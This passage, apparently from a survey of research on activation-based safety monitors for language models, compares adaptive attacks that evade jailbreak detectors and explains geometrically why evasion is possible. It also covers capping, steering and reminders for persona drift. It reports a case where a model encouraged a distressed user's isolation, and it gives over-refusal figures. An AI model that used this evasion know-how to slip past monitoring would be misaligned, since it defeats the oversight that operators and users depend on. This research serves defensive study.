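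The probe takes this list of angles as input. If an update rotates the whole activation space, *x* and the anchors *aₖ* rotate together and the angles stay the same. Other changes, such as adding a constant to every activation, alter the angles. After each update, the operator only has to run the anchors through the new model, without labelling anything.

Probes built this way kept their AUROC better than standard probes when the model changed, and worked to some extent in other models. On one set of replies that Llama Guard had labelled safe or unsafe, a probe averaged an AUROC of 0.949 in the model it was trained on and 0.864 in a different one. On a second set, the figures were 0.875 and 0.836. Some tasks transferred less well. A probe that predicted the right answers to trick questions fell from 0.891 to 0.725, although a probe trained in the new model could still find the information.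 Bakker and Louizos judge transfer mainly by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so an operator who moves a probe to another model would still need harmless traffic from that model to choose one.

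## What happens when the attacker knows about the monitor?

Attackers with full access to a model and its monitor can usually find jailbreaks that the monitor misses, especially if it reads only a few directions in the model's activations. Such attacks weakened some newer monitors much less in tests by the monitors' own developers. People who could only send messages to Anthropic's monitored system rarely got past it.

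Obfuscated activations are geometrically possible and have also been demonstrated in experiments. Derya and Sunar cite a 2024 study by Bailey and colleagues, which found that attackers could evade several kinds of activation monitor by optimising against them.

Many evaluations still don't test attackers who know about the monitor. *Beyond AUROC* (November 2026) evaluates jailbreak detectors using only published jailbreaks and treats adaptive evasion as a stronger threat outside its scope. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports good results against two standard attacks, but warns that these results can't establish security because neither attack took the probes into account.

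### Attackers with full access

In a full-access test, the attacker knows the model's weights and how the monitor works, and runs an automated search for a prompt that gets a harmful answer without raising an alarm.

JBShield, a detector for Llama-3-8B and similar models, takes one reading for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and raises an alarm only if both are high. Its developers tested it against an attack adjusted to evade it and reported a success rate of 0%. Derya and Sunar later built a stronger attack, and five versions of it succeeded 40.6% to 53.4% of the time. The jailbreak reading was high for every prompt, but the harmful-content reading was almost always low, so JBShield rarely raised an alarm. When they recalibrated JBShield with different amounts of data, the attack's success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

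These rates appear to leave out requests for which the search found no candidate prompt. In the 53.4% test, the search found candidates for 88 of 100 requests, which gives 47 successes across all 100.

Derya and Sunar then proposed RTV, which looks for unusual combinations of refusal readings across layers and tokens. At a false positive rate of 5%, RTV flagged all 164 prompts that they had built to evade JBShield, and at 1% it flagged 81% of them. For RTV, however, those prompts were a static attack. When they gave an attacker full knowledge of RTV, including its calibration data and threshold, the best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many search steps on average as the attack on JBShield. Per success, the cost was about 100 times as high:

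$$\frac{13/0.07}{1/0.534} \approx 99$$

Most of that computing went into failed attempts. The successful ones took only about 4.6 times as many steps as the average attack on JBShield, so getting some requests past RTV took fairly little computing.

The 7% may understate what a determined attacker could do. Derya and Sunar attribute it to a conflict between suppressing refusal and looking harmless. But models don't refuse harmless requests, and in Arditi and colleagues' suffix experiment, a jailbreak lowered the refusal signal to about the level of harmless requests. The printed formula for the attack on RTV also doesn't seem to match the description of the attack. If the code has the same mismatch, the attack was weaker than intended.

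Hu and colleagues tested SALO, which looks for strong local patterns in the middle layers, on 70 prompts with Qwen2.5-7B. SALO flagged 59 of them (84.3%), and the model gave harmful answers to 7%. This 7% isn't comparable with RTV's rate because it includes harmful answers that SALO flagged. Only one answer (1.4%) was both harmful and unflagged. It was a review of a product the reviewer had never used, which is dishonest but not very dangerous. With so few prompts, the true rate of harmful, unflagged answers could be almost 7%. The search also used only about a tenth as many steps as in the RTV test.

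The largest comparison is in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They attacked four earlier detectors and their own, MTK, with 500 jailbreak prompts per test. HiddenDetect compares activations with a vector built from refusal words. SaP marks out a safe region of activation space with many flat boundaries, HSF applies a small neural network to the last layer, and GradSafe uses gradients instead of activations. MTK ranks stored examples by their closeness to the prompt at every layer and looks for unusual changes in the rank of the nearest harmless ones. They set all the thresholds to target a false positive rate of 5%.

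| Detector | Attacks flagged, Llama2-7B | Attacks flagged, Vicuna-7B | Harmful and unflagged, Llama2-7B | Harmful and unflagged, Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 0% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 0% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 85% | 17% | 13% |

HiddenDetect flagged 83% of jailbreaks from an ordinary version of the same attack, so the fall to 4% or less came from the attacker's adjustments. Zhang and colleagues calculated the last two columns by multiplying the share of harmful answers by the share of unflagged prompts. This assumes that a prompt that evades the detector is as likely as any other to get a harmful answer.

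MTK's ranks change in jumps, which are hard for an automated search to follow, so Zhang and colleagues had to attack an approximation of the score. A search better suited to ranks might find more prompts that MTK misses.

Some developers report that their own monitors failed. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests with Llama-3-8B and 47 of 50 with Qwen2-1.5B. The paper's detector flagged none of them, even though the attack targeted only the model's refusals, not the detector. A high AUROC doesn't rule out such failures, because an attacker can keep changing a prompt until its score falls below the threshold.

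*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tests a probe that reads the start of the model's reply. On Llama, the probe caught 65% of attacks selected for their low probe scores, and 30% of the attacks succeeded. On Mistral, it caught none of the adaptive attacks. In another test on Llama, the probe stopped every attack but also every harmless reply.

### Attackers who can only send messages

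Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for jailbreaks in Anthropic's cascade. Participants had to find a single strategy that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy worked on a question if the resulting answer met at least half as many grading criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. A strategy that worked on more than five questions was a "high-risk vulnerability", and one that worked on all eight was a universal jailbreak.

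Participants made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. They averaged about 114 attempts per hour, so many were probably scripted or small variations on one another.

An earlier cascade without a probe had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.74 vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities turn up independently, the chance of finding at most one is

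$$e^{-1.74}(1 + 1.74) \approx 48\%$$

The test therefore gives no clear evidence that the probe made the system harder to break. The new system, which used about an eighth of the compute, was not noticeably easier to break in the test.

Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no such discovery for the version with the probe, but the earlier case shows that a bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks that other experts find.

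Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind are more pessimistic. They write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and that preventing such attacks may be impossible, citing a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues. In their closest test to an adaptive attack, the selected probe missed 42.5% of requests rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a text classifier, missed 33.9%, so the weakness isn't confined to activation monitors. They also tried rewriting requests repeatedly with feedback on what had worked, but this was not significantly better than a single rewrite.

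### Why these results can all hold

The tests gave attackers different access and effort, and counted different things as success.

| Defence | Attacker's access | Effort | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | Full | Automated search | One harmful, unflagged answer | Up to 53.4%, or 64.1% after recalibration |
| RTV | Full | 13 times as many steps as for JBShield | One harmful, unflagged answer | 7% |
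| SALO | Full | Short search on 70 prompts | One harmful, unflagged answer | 1.4% |
| MTK | Full | Search on 500 prompts per model | One harmful, unflagged answer (estimated) | 13% to 17% |
| Anthropic's cascade | Messages only | About 198,000 attempts | Detailed answers to at least six of eight questions | One strategy |
| Google DeepMind's selected probe | None | A fixed set of rewritten requests | One unflagged request | 42.5% |

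An attacker with full access can measure how close each prompt comes to evading the monitor, while an outsider sees only the returned text and whether the system cut it off. Full access is rare, however. People who run an open model can leave the monitor out, so tests with full access matter mostly if a company's weights leak, or if prompts developed on an open model also work on a closed one. Derya and Sunar note that optimised suffixes can transfer between models. To evade a monitor as well, such a prompt would have to get past directions that the attacker has never seen.

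One success in 198,000 messages is also not comparable with success on 7% of requests. Anthropic counts every message as an attempt. The RTV test counts a whole automated search as one attempt, even though the search can try thousands of prompts for a single harmful request.

An attack's success rate also falls sharply if it must get several detailed answers. Suppose an attack gets a harmful answer to any one question 53.4% of the time, as in the strongest of the first five JBShield tests, and the questions are independent. It would get at least six of eight answers 19% of the time, and all eight only 0.7% of the time. Both figures would be lower if each answer also had to be detailed. The stricter standard matters for someone trying to make a weapon, who probably needs many correct answers, but not for an attacker who needs just one fact.

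A cascade of probes can be harder to evade than its parts. *BASIS* (2026) guards against prompt injection with two probes, one that looks for a planted instruction and one that predicts whether it will take effect. Without an adaptive attacker, 0.6% of attacks succeeded. Attacks with full access weakened the system, especially when they targeted the second probe. Attacks on the first probe often got the model to obey the planted instruction but didn't reliably get past the cascade.

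An attacker could get past both stages of Anthropic's system by evading only the probe, because the text classifier reads only the exchanges that the probe passes on. The protection comes from the probe's low threshold. The probe passes on 5.5% of ordinary traffic, so a harmful exchange would have to score lower than those exchanges from the request to the end of the reply.

Finally, it matters who did the testing. JBShield went from 0% to 53% when the attacker was no longer one of its developers. MTK's developers found the failures of HiddenDetect, SaP, HSF and GradSafe, while the good results for RTV, SALO and MTK all come from their own developers, who may have tested honestly but less inventively than a rival would. Anthropic's test is stronger in this respect because outsiders with a financial reason to succeed carried out the attacks, although the company designed the test and graded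 the answers.

### Is there always room to hide?

The main argument against activation monitors is geometric. If activations have *n* entries and a monitor measures *k* independent directions, then the activations with any given set of readings,

$$\{\,a : a \cdot d_1 = c_1,\; \ldots,\; a \cdot d_k = c_k\,\},$$

form a space of *n* − *k* dimensions. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 entries, so a monitor that measured 15 directions in one activation would leave 4,081 dimensions free. RTV's 15 readings come from different layers and tokens, so each of them constrains only one dimension of its own activation. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about SaP, whose many boundaries still left the attacker a great deal of freedom.

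However, an attacker can influence activations only by choosing text, and many combinations of activations may not correspond to any text. This restricts the attacker, but 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10¹⁰⁰ different texts, and the searches against JBShield and HiddenDetect found suitable ones without great difficulty.

Measuring more directions is not enough to solve the problem. According to Derya and Sunar, Bailey and colleagues evaded monitors that apply the Mahalanobis distance to whole activations, which have thousands of dimensions. Such a monitor accepts any activation close enough to the harmless group, but an activation that close can still lead to a harmful answer.

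The opposing argument is that it is hard to hide the signal and still get a harmful answer. If a monitor reads the model's understanding of a harmful request, hiding the signal may mean that the model no longer understands the request. Hu and colleagues call this "semantic collapse". Of the 11 prompts that evaded SALO, ten got no harmful answer. One of those ten distorted a request about manipulating financial markets so much that the model discussed a programming tool instead.

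RTV had the opposite result, since every prompt that evaded it also got a harmful answer. The attack on SALO prioritized evasion over getting an answer, so the attack, rather than SALO, may be why so many of its prompts stopped making sense. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, hiding the signal usually left the request intact. The models gave harmful answers to 57% to 92% of the prompts aimed at the four earlier detectors, while detection was between 0% and 28%.

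A weaker version of the argument is that the model still understands the request but answers it less competently. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The model scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. Guessing among four options would score 25% on average, so the first jailbreak removed most of the model's advantage over guessing. Both jailbreaks were of kinds that had evaded Anthropic's earlier text classifiers, so the loss came from disguising text rather than obfuscating activations. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests attackers could develop others that preserve more of the model's ability.

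The geometric argument has better support for monitors that read a few directions, at least in open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and against attackers with full access. There is less evidence that evading a monitor must make the model's answer worse, mainly ten failed prompts in one small test and two jailbreaks aimed at text classifiers. RTV and MTK show that some designs make evasion take more effort or succeed less often, but neither shows that evasion must worsen the answer.

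### Persona-drift monitors

No one appears to have published an adaptive test of a monitor for persona drift. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 combinations of a persona jailbreak and a harmful question from an existing collection, without adjusting any of them to keep the projection on the Assistant Axis high.

Because such a monitor reads a single direction, the geometric argument applies fully to it. The reading can also fail when no one is trying to evade the monitor, as happened in half of the runs of the insider-trading conversation.

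How much evasion matters depends on what the monitor is for. A distressed user whose chatbot gradually becomes a flattering companion isn't trying to fool a monitor, so false alarms and missed drift matter more there than evasion. In a persona jailbreak, the user is an attacker, and there is no published figure for how often the monitor would still work once attackers knew about it.

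## What can be done when a monitor raises an alarm?

An operator can refuse to answer, send the conversation to a second check, correct the model's activations, or remind the model of its role. Refusing is the surest way to stop a harmful reply, but it is also the worst option for the user when the alarm is false. Corrections and reminders suit persona drift better because they let the conversation continue. However, researchers have tried them on only a few kinds of conversation.

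### Refusing or checking again

The simplest response is to replace the model's reply with a prepared refusal. Harmful content then gets through only if the detector misses it, but harmless requests that set off the detector are refused too.

Bosco and Srinivasan measured how often harmless requests are refused when a model refuses everything its monitor flags. They tested Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model without attention, on harmless requests from a test set called OR-Bench-hard. Without a monitor, the model refused 32.5% of them. The monitor flagged 21%, and refusing everything it flagged raised the total to 47.5%. The increase was 15 percentage points rather than 21 because the model would have refused some of the flagged requests anyway.

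In a cascade, a second check prevents many of these false refusals. For persona drift, that check would have to test whether an unusually warm or strange reply is also harmful, which the published cascades don't do.

### Activation capping

Activation capping is a correction that Lu and colleagues designed for persona drift. It sets a minimum *τ* for the projection on the Assistant Axis and raises any activation that falls below it:

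$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here *h* is the activation and *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. Suppose the projection of *h* onto *v* is 1.2 and the minimum is 2. The difference is −0.8, so the rule adds 0.8 times *v* to *h*, which raises the projection to 2. If the projection is 2.5, the smaller of 0.5 and 0 is 0, so the activation does not change.

With the toy direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 0) has a projection of 1.2, which is 0.8 below the minimum of 2. Capping adds 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.64), which gives (2.48, 0.64) and raises the projection to 2. The part of the activation at right angles to the axis doesn't change, so most of the information about the subject of the conversation can remain. Capping needs no separate alarm because it checks every token and corrects only the shortfall.

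To choose the minimum, Lu and colleagues measured projections in 912,000 responses from the default Assistant and the role-playing experiments. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving ability. They report that the default Assistant's mean is at about the same level. This is puzzling because the Assistant is near the high end of the axis, so it should score above most role-played characters. Perhaps they counted the percentiles from the Assistant end. Anyone reproducing the method should compare the minimum with the Assistant's mean instead of relying on the percentile alone.

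The best settings capped several neighbouring layers at once (46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B, and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). Each layer has its own axis.

Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts, each combining a persona jailbreak with a harmful question. This reduction is relative, so a model that originally answered 80% of such prompts harmfully would still answer about 32% of them harmfully. Lu and colleagues chose the settings partly by their results on these prompts, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

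The chosen settings did not lower performance on four benchmarks: 541 problems from IFEval (following instructions), 1,400 from MMLU Pro (general knowledge), 1,000 from GSM8k (mathematics) and 171 from EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence). Some settings raised a few scores slightly.

### Capping in a conversation with a distressed user

In one case study, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience that they were afraid to share with anyone else. Qwen presented itself as a companion who would always listen. It supported the user's idea of withdrawing from society, promised to stay with them forever, and missed a possible allusion to suicide. The projection of Qwen's activations on the Assistant Axis fell slowly throughout the conversation.

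Lu and colleagues then replayed the same user messages with capping. Qwen still offered emotional support but encouraged the user to connect with people in their life. In the similar conversation with Llama, the capped model recognised the user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. Lu and colleagues claim only that the original replies were clearly inappropriate, not that the capped replies were the best possible.

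The replays show that capping can change what a model says at a dangerous point in a conversation, but not how the whole conversation would have gone, because the user's later messages were responses to the uncapped model. A real user might have argued with the capped model, left, or felt better sooner. Lu and colleagues also used these case studies to confirm their choice of settings, so the cases are not an independent test.

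### What the capping benchmarks leave out

None of the four benchmarks measures how well the model plays a character the user legitimately wants. A language learner might ask it to play a rude shopkeeper, or a novelist might ask for a villain's monologue. Capping pulls the model back towards the Assistant in both cases, so its replies could become blander or keep breaking character.

The evidence on whether capping impairs role-play is mixed. With capping, Qwen still agreed to play the insider-trading broker from the persona jailbreak, but it steered the user towards legal alternatives or refused. So capping doesn't necessarily prevent role-play, but a character who redirects every harmful request would be of little use to a novelist. *Many Are My Names* reports that narrative and role-play features overlap, which is a reason to expect capping to affect fiction more generally.

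Yoo and colleagues found that in other languages, the default Assistant is already below the minimum set from English data. Capping with that minimum could therefore keep correcting ordinary conversations in those languages.

### Steering towards refusal after a detector fires

Bosco and Srinivasan tested a correction that pushes the model towards refusing. A probe scores the prompt once, and if the score is above a threshold, a "gate" opens and the software adds a fixed amount of the refusal direction for the rest of the reply:

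$$y_t \leftarrow y_t + \alpha\,\hat{u}$$

Here *yₜ* is a layer's output at token *t* before the model adds it to the residual stream, *û* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and *α* sets the strength. Unlike capping, the gate pushes equally hard whether or not the model was about to refuse. Bosco and Srinivasan decide whether to open the gate once per prompt, because the tokens of a reply to a flagged prompt also tend to score as harmful. If they decided again at every token, the gate would keep reopening and push everything towards refusal.

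They expected the gate to be less brittle than a fixed projection, which removes the same few directions from the residual stream on every prompt. Later layers can still carry the information in other directions after such a projection. The gate acts on the model's decision for the whole reply, so they argue that it leaves no fixed set of directions for later layers to avoid.

They compared these methods on Falcon-Mamba-7B with 200 harmful prompts for each kind of jailbreak. Prefix injection makes the reply begin with words of agreement. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest prompts that the model refused.

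| Response | Attack success, prefix injection | Attack success, persona role-play | Attack success, fictional framing | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
| Fixed projection | 95.0% | 87.5% | 94.5% | 9.0% |
| Push on every prompt | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Push only after the detector fires | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |

The gate did far better than the fixed projection, but the table doesn't support the explanation about brittleness very well. Pushing on every prompt stopped just as many attacks, so the detector helped by sparing harmless prompts. The choice of where to estimate the refusal direction mattered more, as it had in Bosco and Srinivasan's tests on other models. When the direction came from the residual stream, the push mostly produced broken, repetitive text.

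The 12.0% in the last row also makes the gate look better than it is, because Bosco and Srinivasan had trained the detector not to flag this kind of prompt. On OR-Bench-hard, the gate raised refusals of harmless requests from 32.5% to 46.3%, almost as much as the fixed refusal did. The model refused 94% of the harmless requests that the detector flagged. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the gate matches a fixed refusal but doesn't beat it, and they present the gate mainly as evidence about where models represent refusal. An operator who wants the model to refuse can therefore send a prepared message instead.

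The gate was also weak against role-play. Of 200 gated replies to role-play prompts, 169 opened with a refusal-like disclaimer, compared with 13 before gating, but in 28 of those 169 the model then visibly complied. The push had changed how the reply began, but the character described in the prompt still influenced the rest. In Mistral-7B, the gate raised the success rate of role-play attacks from 63.5% to 78.0%.

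Combining the push towards refusal with a second correction, which removed the direction that the role-play prompt had introduced, lowered attack success on Falcon-Mamba to 17.5%. Removing that direction alone left it at 79.5%. The combination helped less in Mistral, where attack success fell from 86% to 51%, and it failed in two other kinds of model. Stopping a persona jailbreak may therefore require correcting the model's character as well as its tendency to refuse, but no single method has worked across models.

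### Adjusting the strength continuously

Dang and colleagues avoid choosing a direction at all. Their method, TERM, uses the accumulated attention-entropy signal to change how much one layer contributes to the residual stream. If *R* is the layer's usual contribution and *C* is the signal, which lies between 0 and 1, the layer adds *ωR* instead of *R* at recent tokens:

$$\omega = \max(1 - \beta C,\; -1)$$

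When *C* is near 0, the model runs almost normally. If *βC* is 0.4, the layer contributes 60% of its usual amount, and if *βC* is 1.5, it contributes half the usual amount with the sign reversed.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks blocked, no defence | 38.1% | 41.4% | 30.3% |
| Jailbreaks blocked, TERM | 97.0% | 98.4% | 89.3% |
| Harmless prompts refused, no defence | 5.6% | 5.0% | 13.7% |
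| Harmless prompts refused, TERM | 1.4% | 0.6% | 6.8% |

TERM blocked more jailbreaks on average than the seven methods it was compared with, and refused fewer harmless prompts. On Llama it kept 94.3% of the normal generation speed. The gains were much smaller in some other models, such as Qwen3-8B, where the share of jailbreaks blocked rose only from 66.7% to 68.4%.

How TERM achieves this is unclear. The correction becomes stronger as the signal rises, but flagging high values caught almost no jailbreaks in the detection tests, so jailbreaks may not receive the strongest correction. Reversing the layer's contribution was essential. A version that could only shrink it blocked just 41.7% of jailbreaks in Llama.

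The method also depends on careful calibration. Llama refused 77.8% of harmless prompts when the method did not compare entropy with each prompt's starting value, and 83.4% without accumulation over time. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work.

### Reminding the model of its role

A reminder is text that the software inserts into the conversation, so it works even on models whose activations the operator can't change. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reminders work better when a monitor decides when to send them.

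In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four language models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms, giving a total score from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the models drifted out of the role.

Some conversations received reminders on a fixed schedule, while others received one only when the rating had moved about 4.3 points or more from its first value. The reminder was either the full role description, repeated, or two general sentences. In another condition, a second language model compared the student's recent behaviour with the first ratings and wrote a specific instruction, such as to show more restlessness.

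| Reminder | Timing | Median number sent | Final rating | Reduction in rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 7.6 | – |
| Full description | Fixed schedule | 3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | When drift appears | 4 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two general sentences | Fixed schedule | 3 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two general sentences | When drift appears | 5 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Tailored to behaviour | When drift appears | 3 | 18.9 | 87% |

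Using the monitor only to time reminders did no better than the fixed schedule, within statistical uncertainty, even though it led to more reminders. Leins and colleagues suggest that a triggered reminder necessarily comes late because the model has to drift before the monitor can react. Tailored reminders reduced drift most, so in this study the monitor was more useful for deciding what to correct than when to correct it.

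The 87% may be too optimistic. The model that wrote the instructions received ratings on the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so it could steer the student towards a better score. Leins and colleagues also didn't test tailored reminders on a fixed schedule, which would have separated the effect of content from the effect of timing. The models were drifting out of an assigned role, not away from the default Assistant, and the ratings were based on text rather than activations.

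If the result carries over, a monitor that reads only the Assistant Axis would be at a disadvantage, because a single projection can trigger a reminder but can't show what the reminder should address. Persona vectors for separate traits could show this, and so could a language model that reads the conversation.

Ding and colleagues tested a reminder for the default Assistant, which they call A-anchor, in their long coding sessions. It is a scripted exchange of about 78 tokens, inserted once. One part tells the model that it is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and the other shows it how to answer with a bare command. They compared A-anchor with other insertions in ten sessions, using Claude Sonnet 5 and the same 0-to-3 scale of Assistant-like manner.

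| Insertion | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Exchanges of similar structure about unrelated tasks | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| A-anchor | 2.91 |
| The same instruction given twice, without the demonstration | 2.99 |

Any orderly exchange helped a little, so part of the effect is a general reset. The content of A-anchor added about a further 0.9 points. But some test questions are about the model's preferences, and the reminder has just stated that it has none, so a high score may show only that the model followed a recent instruction.

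On four formatting tasks that the reminder didn't demonstrate, the model complied 82.1% of the time without an insertion, 90.2% with A-anchor and 89.4% after an unrelated exchange about unit conversions. The part of the reminder about being an assistant therefore seems to have made no difference on these tasks. The effect on manner did last, however, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had the maximum score after 20 further exchanges. A reminder this short and lasting could be sent at intervals without any monitor, so a monitor is worth using only if it adds enough beyond that.

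### What a false alarm costs

The best response depends on how often alarms are correct and on what happens when they aren't. Let *p* be the share of alarms that are correct, *H* the harm in such a conversation, *r* the share of that harm the response prevents, and *c* the cost of responding to a harmless conversation. The average benefit per alarm is

$$p\,r\,H - (1-p)\,c$$

Suppose 15% of alarms are correct. A refusal prevents all the harm but makes a harmless user 30 units worse off. Capping activations prevents 60% of the harm and makes a harmless user 2 units worse off.

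| Harm in a correctly flagged conversation | Benefit of refusing | Benefit of capping |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −10.5 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 124.5 | 88.3 |

These figures are invented, but they show why operators might choose different responses for different risks. Refusing can be worth many false alarms when the possible harm is very large, as with help in making a weapon. For smaller harms, a weaker response that rarely bothers anyone can be better. The example also assumes that capping does little harm, which remains an assumption until someone measures its effect on role-play and fiction.

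Emotional conversations are especially difficult because they lower the projection without any attack. Lu and colleagues' examples of messages that cause drift include one from a user whose hands had shaken badly in a pottery class. Nothing in that message calls for a refusal, and a user who has just confided something painful could feel rejected by one. But Qwen encouraged a user's isolation in this kind of conversation, so ignoring the alarm is also risky.

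A correction or a reminder at least keeps the conversation going. Capping interferes little when the drift is slight, but EQ-Bench uses separate problems, so it can't measure whether a capped model remains comforting over a long exchange. A-anchor's wording would fit poorly, because a model that has just been told it has no opinions about the user might turn cold. A tailored reminder could tell the model to stay warm, stop promising to be the user's only companion, and encourage contact with other people.
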